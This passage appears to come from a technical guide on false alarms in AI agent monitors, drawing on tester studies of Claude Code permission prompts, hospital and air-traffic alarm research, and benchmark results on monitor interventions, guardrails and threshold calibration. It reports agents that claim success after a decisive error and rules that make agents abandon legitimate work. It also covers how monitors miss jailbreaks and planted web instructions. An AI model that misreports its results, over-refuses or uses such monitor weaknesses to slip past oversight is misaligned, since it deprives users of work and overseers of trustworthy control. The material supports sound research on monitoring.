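Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with repeated harmless prompts wearing down attention. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so repetition during the session explains only a small part of the failure. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real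 damage.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, testers who saw the prompt late may have worked differently from the others, which could explain some of the drop.

The result is strong evidence that people can miss obvious dangers in routine prompts, but weaker evidence of how often developers miss them in their own projects. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, although knowing that they were being watched may have made them more careful. The company that makes the classifier also commissioned the comparison, and because all 1,053 commands were dangerous, a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

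The commands were also the kind a classifier should handle well, because the danger was visible in the text. In Ji and colleagues' test of ambiguous requests, the classifier blocked only about 30% of the unauthorised actions it checked. When a request is ambiguous, the user has an advantage because she knows whether she meant the remote branches or only her local ones. The tester study didn't measure this advantage, since the testers weren't protecting work they had planned themselves.

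In ordinary use, many people stop answering the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Yet users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work, so they are evidently still willing to review some of what the agent proposes. Many of the rejected plans may have been safe, though, and users may just have preferred a different approach.

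None of this shows how people would respond to a monitor that rarely interrupted them and was right 17% of the time when it did. Some evidence comes from hospitals and air traffic control centres, where people have worked with unreliable alarms for decades.

### Alarm fatigue among nurses

Alarm fatigue means that people respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no action. Hospitals treat it as a major threat to patients, but Bonafide, Lin and colleagues noted in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015) that little empirical data supported its existence. They filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that nurses responded more slowly to a patient's alarms if they had recently had more non-actionable alarms from that patient. They called the study exploratory and said its sample was too small to adjust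 for several other influences at once.

The researchers deliberately avoided the words "true" and "false", whose meanings vary between studies. A heart monitor may correctly detect that a child's pulse is above the limit when the child doesn't need any help. That alarm interrupts the nurse as much as one from a loose sensor.

A later, larger study, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), used more than 500 hours of video of 38 nurses caring for 100 children. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, a precision of about 0.4%. The typical response took 10.4 minutes, but HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that nurses responded to the 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average.

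So nurses responded quickly to the alarms that mattered, even though more than 99% of the alarms around them didn't. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* lists alarms for a lethal heart rhythm among those with the fastest responses. Nurses could judge an alarm by information such as its type and what they knew about the patient. A nurse who takes ten minutes to respond to an alarm that needs no action may be using their time sensibly.

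Other results do suggest fatigue. Nurses responded faster early in their shifts and when they had less than a year's experience. They also responded faster if they had previously responded to an alarm that needed intervention, which would make sense if people adjust their effort to the precision they have experienced. But the patients in those cases may simply have been sicker, and an observational study can't easily separate the two explanations.

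Reviews of the wider literature are similarly cautious. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, which covered articles up to April 2015, called the evidence for alarm fatigue "emerging". It described wider alarm limits and short delays as promising but unproven ways to reduce alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, by Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, drew on 13 articles and found that nurses reported harm to their own work and to patient safety. Such reports are good evidence that alarms burden nurses, but they can't show how often a nurse missed an important one.

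### The cry-wolf effect in air traffic control

The cry-wolf effect is narrower than alarm fatigue. It occurs when people ignore correct alarms, or respond to them late, because earlier alarms were false. Axelsson thought most operators would have lost all faith in a detector by the time half its alarms were false. He based this on research in settings such as power stations and ships, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. He also repeated the old security lore that a burglar should try to get past an alarm during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

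Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the effect in real work in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close. The researchers examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US centres and recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long the response took and whether the aircraft came too close.

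Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, close to Axelsson's figure. But centres with more false alerts didn't have more missed or late responses to true ones, and their aircraft didn't come too close more often, so the cry-wolf effect "appeared to be absent". Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which suggests that they had already seen the problem.

The study compared only five centres, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also can't show what happens when almost every alert is false. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African system and judged 313 of them false. Controllers might well treat such a system differently from one that is right about half the time.

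Laboratory research gives more support to the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it doesn't. False alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance, and earlier experiments tended to support both predictions. If a developer raises a monitor's threshold to win back reviewers' trust in its alarms, the monitor may miss more problems, which would give reviewers a reason to trust it less when it is silent.

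Missing responses alone don't establish a cry-wolf effect in the field. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many of the alerts were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated, partly from how often and when controllers responded, that 62% of conflict alerts at en-route centres were nuisances. That method could count a real alert as a nuisance if a controller wrongly ignored it. Wickens and colleagues avoided this problem by classifying alerts as true or false separately from how controllers responded.

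Reviewing an agent probably differs from these jobs mainly in how much the person already knows. A controller has been watching the traffic and a nurse knows the patient, so each can check an alarm against other evidence. Someone who returns to a coding agent after an hour may see only a command and the agent's reason for running it. A record of what the command would change might help them as much as a more precise monitor. The tester study varied neither the precision of the prompts nor the evidence that came with them, so it can't show which would help more.

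## What a false alarm does to a running task

A false alarm can also make the agent abandon a correct plan. An accurate failure predictor makes an agent more reliable only if its interventions rescue enough failing runs and do little damage to sound ones. Vasudev and colleagues tested a monitor that scored very well on recorded runs. On live runs, it cut one agent's success rate by more than 25 percentage points on two of three benchmarks.

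### Rescued and disrupted runs

Suppose an agent attempts the same *N* tasks twice, once alone and once with a monitor that can intervene. Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail when the agent works alone. The monitor rescues a share *r* of these, which adds *p* × *r* × *N* successes. It also disrupts a share *d* of the tasks that would have succeeded, which removes (1 − *p*) × *d* × *N* successes. Dividing by *N* gives

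change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

The monitor helps when *p* × *r* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *d*. Adding *p* × *d* to both sides gives *p* × (*r* + *d*) > *d*, so the agent must fail more often than

break-even failure rate = *d* / (*r* + *d*)

In one of Vasudev and colleagues' tests, an agent working alone answered 58 of 100 questions correctly. With the monitor on, it got 7 of the other 42 right but got 11 of the 58 wrong, for a total of 54 correct answers. The recovery rate *r* was 17% and the disruption rate *d* was 19%. At those rates, the monitor would have helped only above a break-even failure rate of 53%, and the agent working alone failed 42% of the time.

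Both rates depend on the monitor's accuracy and on how the agent reacts to alarms. The disruption rate is the share of sound runs that get a false alarm, multiplied by the share of those that the alarm ruins. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of failing runs and rescues a fifth of the runs it flags, so *r* is 18%. If it also flags 10% of sound runs and ruins half of those, *d* is 5% and the break-even failure rate is 22%. If it flags 60% of sound runs and still ruins half of those, *d* rises to 30% and the break-even rate to about 63%.

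### An accurate monitor that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues' monitor was a small language model trained on 7,636 steps from earlier runs. At each step, it estimated the chance that the run would fail. On 1,372 steps from tasks it hadn't seen, it had an area under the ROC curve of 0.94.

The researchers then let the monitor intervene whenever its estimate exceeded 0.6, up to three times per run. It either rolled back the agent's last action so that the agent could try again, or issued a warning and left the action in place. The researchers tested each response with the monitor's raw scores and with scores rescaled to better match real failure rates, making four variants.

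They ran three agents on HotPotQA (questions that need facts from several articles), GAIA (research tasks with web searches and other tools) and ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). Changes are in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Agent | Success rate alone | Change with the best variant | Change with the worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 | −7.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
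| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

No variant beat the unmonitored agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. GAIA had only 30 tasks, so a drop of less than about 12 points there could be due to chance, but MiniMax's losses are far too large for chance to explain.

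On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always fail, most variants helped slightly. The best of four variants gained 2.8 points, less than the four-point change the test could reliably detect. Vasudev and colleagues treat this gain as evidence that the monitor helps there, but not as a precise estimate of how much.

A high failure rate isn't enough to make intervention worthwhile. Qwen failed 81% of the GAIA tasks when working alone and did worse with every variant. In a separate test, it failed 90% of the time when writing software patches in a single attempt without running any code. Neither response helped, because a retry gave the model no new information. When *r* is close to zero, the break-even failure rate is close to 100%.

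### Why the monitor flagged so many sound runs

In the test with 100 questions, the monitor intervened at least three times on 78 of them. The agent alone had failed only 42, so at least 36 of those 78 were questions it had answered correctly without help. Despite its ROC area of 0.94, the monitor therefore raised false alarms on at least 62% of the 58 questions the agent had answered correctly alone.

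That figure counts steps, but a false alarm at any step can disrupt a whole run. Another likely reason is that failing runs tend to be longer, so they supply more of the test steps. Their later steps also contain more signs of trouble, such as repeated errors. A monitor could rank those steps well and still have little evidence for judging an agent's first action.

Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds with rollback for Qwen on HotPotQA:

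| Threshold | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | No monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 51% | 43% | 51% | 54% | 52% | 48% | 57% |

The rates go up and down with no clear pattern, which suggests that much of the difference between thresholds is due to chance. The 0.7 threshold may not be the best, but none of the six showed any sign of an improvement.

The researchers also intervened at random steps, as often as the monitor did. Qwen's success rate was 49%, compared with 51% when the monitor chose the steps. This suggests that the monitor's timing was little better than chance on these questions, although a test of this size could miss a difference of several percentage points. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on changing parts of an agent, recommends this kind of comparison, which changes the rule for intervening but not the intervention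 itself.

Nearly all the damage came from very early interventions. In every disrupted run that Vasudev and colleagues analysed, the unmonitored agent had reached the right answer at its first or second step. They recommend letting an agent take at least two steps before the monitor can intervene, and estimate that this recovers 2 to 3 points.

The rule may not suit other tasks. When the researchers allowed interventions only late in the run on ALFWorld, Qwen's gain disappeared. Its success rate was 4.3% with rollback, 5.8% with warnings, and 5.8% with neither. Early interventions probably did the most harm on tasks where the agent's first answer was usually right, and helped most when its first plan was usually wrong.

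Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the monitor's accuracy matters less than how the agent handles the correction. Their estimate of what a perfect predictor could achieve only partly supports this. If rollback happened only on runs that would otherwise fail, Qwen would gain 7.7 points on HotPotQA instead of losing 2.3, and MiniMax would gain 4.0 instead of losing 25.5. Avoiding false alarms would therefore make a large difference, but even a perfect predictor would help only modestly, because these agents turned just 11% to 18% of their failures into successes on another try.

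### How agents react to an alarm

The agent received a standard warning that its action "may lead to task failure", with a request to reconsider but no reason. An agent with a correct answer could learn only that something might be wrong. When asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen immediately gave the right answer, "gweilo". After three interventions, it replaced the English spelling with Chinese characters, and the new answer was counted as wrong.

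One intervention can also lead to more. Qwen immediately identified the star of the sitcom *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*, but the monitor intervened and Qwen started searching. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent eventually ran out of steps without answering. This happened often to MiniMax on HotPotQA, where the share of runs with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

The same process sometimes helped. When asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, Qwen first guessed wrong. The interventions made it look up the answer, and it then answered correctly.

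Rollback with raw scores left GLM's HotPotQA success rate unchanged but cut MiniMax's by 26 points. The number of interventions doesn't explain the gap, because the monitor intervened about 2.5 times per task on GLM and 2.8 times on MiniMax. The two agents evidently react very differently to being told to try again, so a developer who changes the underlying model should retest the intervention, even if the monitor is just as accurate on the new model's runs.

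A more detailed warning doesn't reliably help. Vasudev and colleagues had each agent's own model explain what might be wrong. Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% with the standard warning to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved alone. MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The model had no new evidence when it wrote the explanation, so after a false alarm it could easily invent a convincing reason to abandon a correct answer.

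### Trying the intervention on a small pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the monitor to estimate *p*, *r* and *d*. In their pilot, Qwen attempted 50 ALFWorld tasks. It failed about 89% of the time when working alone, and the estimates were *r* = 12% and *d* = 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore

0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 82%

The agent's failure rate was above this, so the formula predicted a gain:

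0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points

The full test confirmed that the monitor helped, but the gain was smaller than predicted. Qwen failed 94% of the full set of tasks. With that failure rate and the pilot's values of *r* and *d*, the formula predicts a gain of about 8 points, but rollback gained 1 to 2.

One reason is the small sample. A success rate of 10.7% is about five successes in 50 tasks, so the estimate of *d* depends on very few runs. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of *r*. If the true recovery rate were 6% instead of 12%, the break-even rate would be 90%, and the intervention would do slight harm.

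An agent can also fail a task on one run and succeed on the next by chance, without any monitor. On HotPotQA, Qwen answered 57% of the questions correctly in one run, and 68% correctly in at least one of two runs. About 11 questions in 100 therefore went from wrong to right on the second run, and about as many must have gone from right to wrong. The 7 rescues and 11 disruptions in the earlier example are no more than the changes seen here without a monitor, so many of them may have had nothing to do with the monitor.

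Chance changes like these cancel out on average in the overall change in success, but they inflate both *r* and *d*. This makes the break-even rate unreliable for tasks with a different failure rate. A developer can check for chance changes by running the agent twice without the monitor and counting how many outcomes differ.

If the pilot shows that disruption outweighs recovery, Vasudev and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish several runs and choosing the best. Always choosing the better of two runs would gain 7 to 11 points on HotPotQA, but choosing well is difficult. When only one of the two runs had succeeded, their monitor picked it in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. Running a task twice is also safe only if the runs don't change anything outside a sandbox, since two runs of a payment task could pay the same bill twice.

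### Mistakes that agents correct themselves

An alarm can correctly identify a mistake and still disrupt a run that would have succeeded. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. A monitor that intervened at every error would therefore interrupt at least 71% of the runs that were going to succeed.

In *When to Intervene?*, He, Zhang and Li (2026) recorded 725 errors that agents using web services recovered from on their own, often within a few steps. Recovering from an error could help an agent deal with later errors of the same type. The researchers recommend intervening mainly on errors that the agent is unlikely to fix, and propose a method for predicting, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover.

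Waiting to intervene wastes computing time when the run can't be saved. *Failure as a Process* found that agents usually carry on after a decisive error, when they can no longer succeed, and that many then claim success instead of reporting failure. A developer could give the agent a few steps to correct itself and intervene if it makes no progress. Like the persistence rules used for noisy sensors, this delays the response, so it suits a failed search but not a command that would destroy data immediately.

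*Wink* (2026) reports much better results from intervention. Wink detects misbehaviour in coding agents and sends them guidance on correcting it. Among runs with a single intervention, 90.93% recovered. A language model judged each run from the 15 steps after the intervention, and counted it as recovered if the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was clearly making progress.

This figure differs from the recovery rate in the formula, because a run can make progress and still fail. It also doesn't measure how much Wink helped, since some of the agents would have recovered without it. Still, it suggests that agents can often follow a correction that identifies a specific problem, which Vasudev and colleagues' standard warning didn't do.

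### What a false alarm costs under each response

The developer can reduce the damage from false alarms without changing the monitor, by choosing a milder response:

| Response | Usual cost of a false alarm | When it costs much more |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | An extra step or two | The agent drops a correct answer |
| Denial with a reason | One retry | There is no other way to do the task |
| Rollback | The last action and a retry | The action had effects that the system can't undo |
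| Pause for approval | The wait for an answer | Nobody is available to answer |
| Hand-over to a person | The time needed to understand and finish the task | The person has to start again |
| Termination | All the work since the last save | The agent has made only half of a set of changes |

The milder responses also do less to prevent harm. A warning lets the action go ahead, so it's a poor choice for an irreversible deletion. Anthropic uses warnings in Claude Code where stopping the agent would achieve less. If a probe flags a suspected attack in a web page, Claude Code passes the page on with a warning. When one agent hands part of a task to another, the classifier checks the second agent's actions again when that agent finishes. If the classifier finds a problem, the results are returned with a warning instead of being discarded.

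For most other dangerous actions, auto mode blocks the action but lets the agent carry on, which Anthropic calls deny-and-continue. With each block, it tells the agent to look for a safer approach and not to try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the system hands over to the user, or ends the run if the agent is running from a script with no user present.

Anthropic says that the agent usually finds another way after a false alarm, but doesn't say how often. The exceptions could account for most of the lost time. Suppose nine false alarms in ten waste one minute each, and the tenth ends an unattended three-hour run because the monitor blocks every attempt at a necessary command for the same reason. The average loss is then 18.9 minutes per false alarm. If a miss wastes 500 minutes, the threshold under the cost rule is about a 3.6% chance of harm, compared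 with 0.2% if every false alarm wasted only a minute.

The limit of twenty blocks would rarely affect ordinary work, but it could regularly stop work that involves ambiguous requests. At auto mode's measured false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach twenty false alarms after about 5,000 acceptable checked actions. In Ji and colleagues' test, which used ambiguous requests, the classifier blocked about 32% of the authorised actions it checked. At that rate, an agent would reach twenty false alarms after about 63 such actions.

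A false alarm also does more damage when the agent is allowed to continue but can't find another plan that the monitor will accept. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example from robot tests in a simulated home. One of the monitors tested, RoboSafe, checks each of a robot's movements and can prompt it to plan again. It intervened on 91% of safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11% of all the safe tasks, compared with 65% without a monitor. Even if RoboSafe had interrupted every task that the robot completed, the robot finished at most one in eight of the interrupted tasks.

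### Stopping between two changes

Some tasks need two changes, either of which would cause harm without the other. Suppose an agent renames a column in a customer database and then updates the program that reads it. If the monitor blocks the update, the program will look for a column that no longer exists and stop working. It would have kept working if the agent had made both changes or neither.

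The harm an alarm does can therefore change suddenly during a run. A false alarm before the agent renames the column wastes a minute, while one just afterwards could take the program offline. Correct alarms can cause the same problem. If the update contains a real security flaw, the monitor should block it, but somebody still has to change the column's name back.

Developers can reduce this risk with transactions and checkpoints. A transaction groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. It works well within one database, but often can't cover both a database and a separate program. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the system that the developer can restore after a stop. Restoring it will bring back the old column name, but it won't unsend an email, and it may erase changes other people have made since the copy was made.

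An agent can resume more easily if its operations are safe to repeat. If it stops without knowing whether "set the balance to 80" took effect, it can run the command again and get the same result, whereas repeating "subtract 20" could subtract the money twice. Programmers can make a payment safe to repeat by giving it a unique number, so that the bank ignores any second request with the same number.

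The monitor can also check the whole plan before the agent makes its first change, but it then has less detailed evidence because the agent may not have written the later commands yet. Wang and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for robots. A monitor that checks each movement just before it happens has the most concrete evidence, but the robot has often carried out part of the plan by the time the monitor raises an alarm. A robot that has switched on a stove and then can't move the pan may be more dangerous than one that never started.

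Agents may also resume badly after an interruption. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents whose users added, revised or withdrew an instruction partway through a task. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions and failed to bring the website into line with the new request. These interruptions came from users rather than monitors, but an agent that resumes after an alarm has a similar problem and should check what has already changed before it does anything else.

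### Counting the harm that a block prevents

Vasudev and colleagues' monitor was meant to prevent failed tasks, so the success rate is a fair test of it. Many other monitors are meant to prevent harm. If an agent finishes a clean-up by deleting a colleague's branches, a simple success measure may count the run as a success and a block as a disruption. Low task success is therefore weak evidence against a security monitor, because the measure leaves out the harm the monitor prevents.

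This objection holds for correct blocks but not for false alarms, because blocking a harmless action prevents no harm and leaves the user worse off. The developer has to count both the tasks that fail because of the monitor and the harm it prevents.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, measured the losses by running monitors for planted instructions on WebArena's website tasks. They treated every page as harmless, so every alarm was false. The ranges cover agents built on three different language models:

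| Monitor | False alarms, per step | Tasks lost, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard, 4B | 5.1% to 7.2% | 5.9% to 9.0% |
| WebAgentGuard, 8B | 11.6% to 13.6% | 7.9% to 11.5% |
| WARD, both sizes | 0.2% to 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.4% |

The GPT-4o agent averaged about nine and a half steps per task. The larger WebAgentGuard's false-alarm rate for that agent was 13.1% per step, so about three-quarters of runs would contain a false alarm if the errors were independent. Only 7.9% of tasks were lost, probably because the alarms clustered in certain runs and because the agent would have failed many of the affected tasks anyway.

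WARD, Cao and colleagues' own model, didn't gain its advantage by missing attacks. On a test set they built from websites it hadn't seen, the smaller version caught 99.6% of planted instructions, compared with 85.2% for the larger WebAgentGuard. WARD's training data included hard negatives, here harmless messages in the same pop-ups, emails and comments as the attacks.

Wang and colleagues measured losses and prevented harm in the same simulated home. They gave a robot 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones, such as instructions to start a fire. They disguised or reworded the unsafe ones with five kinds of jailbreak, a technique for tricking a model into doing something it would normally refuse. These are the results with GPT-4o planning the robot's movements:

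| Monitor | False alarms, per safe instruction | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe instructions that led to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.8% | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec, checking each movement | 3.4% | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| Llama Guard, checking the text of the plan | 21.7% | 53.0% | 21.2% |
| EMBGuard, checking the text of the plan | 31.1% | 45.8% | 19.6% |
| RoboSafe, checking each movement | 91.0% | 11.3% | 5.8% |

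RoboSafe prevented the most harm but also lost the most ordinary tasks. If 1 instruction in 100 were an attack like these, RoboSafe would lose about 126 ordinary tasks for every harm it prevented, compared with about 67 for EMBGuard, about 44 for Llama Guard and about 8 for AgentSpec. Losing 126 tasks might be worth it to prevent a house fire, but not to keep a plate from breaking.

A developer should look for a better monitor before accepting this tradeoff. When Llama Guard checked the user's instruction instead of the finished plan, harm was about the same, at 20.1%, but false alarms fell from 21.7% to 2.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the plan set off more false alarms because it lists individual movements, and the words for these look more dangerous out of context. At the same attack rate, checking the instruction would lose fewer than 10 ordinary tasks per harm prevented, even if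 every false alarm stopped a task the robot would have completed.

In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2027) tested rules that a coding agent reads before acting. The rules can't block anything, so the closest thing to a false alarm is the agent refusing legitimate work because of them. They ran each of 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without. Every task included one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

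| Outcome, per run | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did something improper | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Agent refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Agent completed all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Agent did everything correctly | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules seem to make the agent slightly worse at legitimate work, although the 7-point drop could be chance, but they make it clearly better overall when improper behaviour is also counted. The reviewers could tell which runs had the rules, and this may have influenced their judgements. The overall benefit would be smaller in ordinary work, where most tasks contain no trap but the agent might still refuse legitimate steps.

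The reviewers found that the rules caused the agent to leave legitimate work undone in 55 of the 300 runs. In 29 of these, the rules had also prevented something improper. The agent was right to avoid the bad step there, but it also gave up on other work that was still safe. A more accurate monitor wouldn't prevent this kind of loss. The agent needs to know exactly what it may not do and that it should finish everything else.

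### Alarms that outsiders trigger on purpose

An outsider may want to stop an agent without taking control of it. If certain text makes a monitor halt the run, anyone who can put that text where the agent will read it can deny the user the agent's services. Cao and colleagues found that many existing monitors flag harmless pages with instruction-like language, such as tutorials and support pages. An attacker could exploit this weakness, and one comment on a popular page could affect every agent that reads it.

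A more accurate monitor doesn't fully solve this problem. The attacker can plant a real attack, which the monitor correctly flags, and if the alarm ends the run, the attacker has still stopped the work. Deny-and-continue is less exposed, but an attacker who repeatedly misled the agent into forbidden actions could trigger three consecutive blocks, which would end an unattended run.

The response to an alarm should therefore affect as little of the task as possible. If the alarm comes from one web page, the system can discard that page and let the agent use other sources. It can also refuse further text from the same source, so that one attacker can't keep triggering alarms. Stopping the whole run makes more sense when the agent has started acting on instructions planted in the source, or when it can't finish the task safely without that source.

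## Calibrating a threshold to a stated false-alarm rate

A developer who knows how much damage a false alarm does can decide how many to tolerate, such as one in ten acceptable runs or one in a hundred. They then need a threshold that stays within that limit on new runs. A threshold that meets the limit on old runs can still exceed it on new ones, as PrefixGuard sometimes did with its 10% limit. Several statistical methods can guarantee the limit if the developer has enough acceptable runs and new runs resemble them.

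### Calibrated probabilities still need a threshold

"Calibration" has two meanings here. Probability calibration means adjusting scores so that events scored at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Threshold calibration means choosing the score that triggers an alarm so that the false-alarm rate stays within a limit.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far scores are from real probabilities. The developer sorts actions into bins by score, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its actions that were harmful. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of actions in each bin:

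ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |average score in bin *b* − share harmful in bin *b*|

Here are the 200 scored actions from the earlier example, assuming that the average score in each bin is its midpoint:

| Score | Actions | Average score | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 90 | 0.1 | 0% | 0.10 |
| 0.2 to just under 0.4 | 55 | 0.3 | 1.8% | 0.28 |
| 0.4 to just under 0.6 | 30 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.40 |
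| 0.6 to just under 0.8 | 15 | 0.7 | 47% | 0.23 |
| 0.8 and above | 10 | 0.9 | 90% | 0 |

The ECE is 0.20, so the scores are off by 20 percentage points on average.

Temperature scaling is a common way to reduce this error. It converts each score *p* to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), divides them by a temperature *T*, and converts the result back to a probability. A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away. With *T* = 2, for example, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.6 becomes 0.55. The developer chooses the *T* that best fits the outcomes of a separate set of labelled actions.

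Temperature scaling works well for a model that is overconfident in both directions. It wouldn't fix the example, where only 10% of the actions in the middle bin are harmful, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature. The developer would also have to add a constant to the log-odds, as in Platt scaling.

Neither method changes which of two actions scores higher. With *T* = 2, a threshold of 0.55 after rescaling flags the same actions as a threshold of 0.6 before it. The ROC curve therefore stays the same, and the developer still has to choose a point on it.

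Calibrated probabilities do make the cost rule usable, because that rule compares the probability of harm with a ratio of costs. They also show what share of alarms is likely to be false, but they don't show the false-alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable actions that trigger an alarm. A monitor that gave every action a score of 10% would have an ECE of zero on these 200 actions, but it would be useless because it couldn't distinguish harmful actions from acceptable ones.

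### Split conformal calibration

Split conformal calibration sets the threshold from acceptable runs alone:

1. Set aside *n* acceptable runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Find the highest score the monitor gives at any step of each run.
3. Sort these *n* scores from lowest to highest.
4. Use the score at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where α is the false-alarm limit per run and the brackets mean rounding up.

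The monitor raises an alarm on a new run if any of its scores exceeds the threshold. With 49 calibration runs and a 10% false-alarm limit, the rank is 50 × 0.9 = 45, so the threshold is the 45th-lowest score, and four calibration runs have scores above it.

This works because, if nothing sets a new acceptable run apart from the other 49, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 50 places when ranked with theirs. It exceeds the old 45th score only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/50, or 10%. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the monitor is.

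A stricter limit requires more calibration runs. A limit of 1% requires at least 99, because the new run's score may exceed the threshold in at most one of 100 possible ranks. With 50 runs, the formula gives 51 × 0.99 = 50.49, which rounds up to rank 51. There is no 51st score, so the only threshold that satisfies the guarantee is infinite.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) ran into this limit in *ConfGuard*. Their monitor protects an LLM agent that schedules maintenance for jet engines, using simulated sensor data. A separate model estimates how many more cycles each engine will last. That estimate should never rise, and should fall by at most one per cycle. If it breaks this pattern by more than a threshold, the monitor treats this as possible sensor tampering and escalates the decision to a human planner. With 50 calibration engines and a 1% false-alarm limit, the monitor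 never escalated. With a 5% limit it escalated 3.0% of clean readings, and with a 20% limit 16.5%. At an assumed $45 per escalation, these last two settings add $1.33 and $7.44 to the cost of each decision.

ConfGuard uses conformal risk control, which generalises the rank rule and needs the same minimum number of runs. It limits the average share of a clean engine's readings that the monitor escalates, but not the share of engines with at least one false alarm, which could be much higher.

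Arunkumar and colleagues also tested calibrating on single readings instead of whole runs. One version of the monitor then escalated 14.0% of clean readings, against a target of 5%. Consecutive readings share 29 of their 30 cycles of data, so they are far from independent. The monitor also compares each estimate only with earlier ones it accepted, so one rejection can leave it using outdated estimates for comparison and lead to several more rejections. Calibrating on whole engines reduced the rate to about 3%.

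### What the guarantee covers

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A particular set may contain unusually quiet runs, which makes the threshold too low. With 49 independent runs and a 10% limit, about 45% of calibration sets produce an actual false-alarm rate above 10%, and about 12% produce one above 15%. A developer who calibrates once and then uses the threshold for months keeps the rate that one set produced.

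The guarantee also requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that the joint probability of the calibration runs and the new run doesn't depend on their order. Exchangeability fails if the developer calibrates on easy tasks and then gives the agent hard ones, if someone adjusts the monitor after looking at its scores on the calibration runs, or if the agent changes later.

Mislabelled runs cause a problem that is harder to notice, because the false-alarm figures will look normal. Suppose three of the 49 calibration runs were undetected failures, and they have the three highest scores. Only one truly acceptable run then lies above the 45th score, so the monitor will raise fewer false alarms than the developer allowed and miss more failures.

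### Learn-then-Test

Learn-then-Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2021, gives a stronger guarantee. With a stated confidence, usually 95%, the threshold it produces has a true false-alarm rate within the limit.

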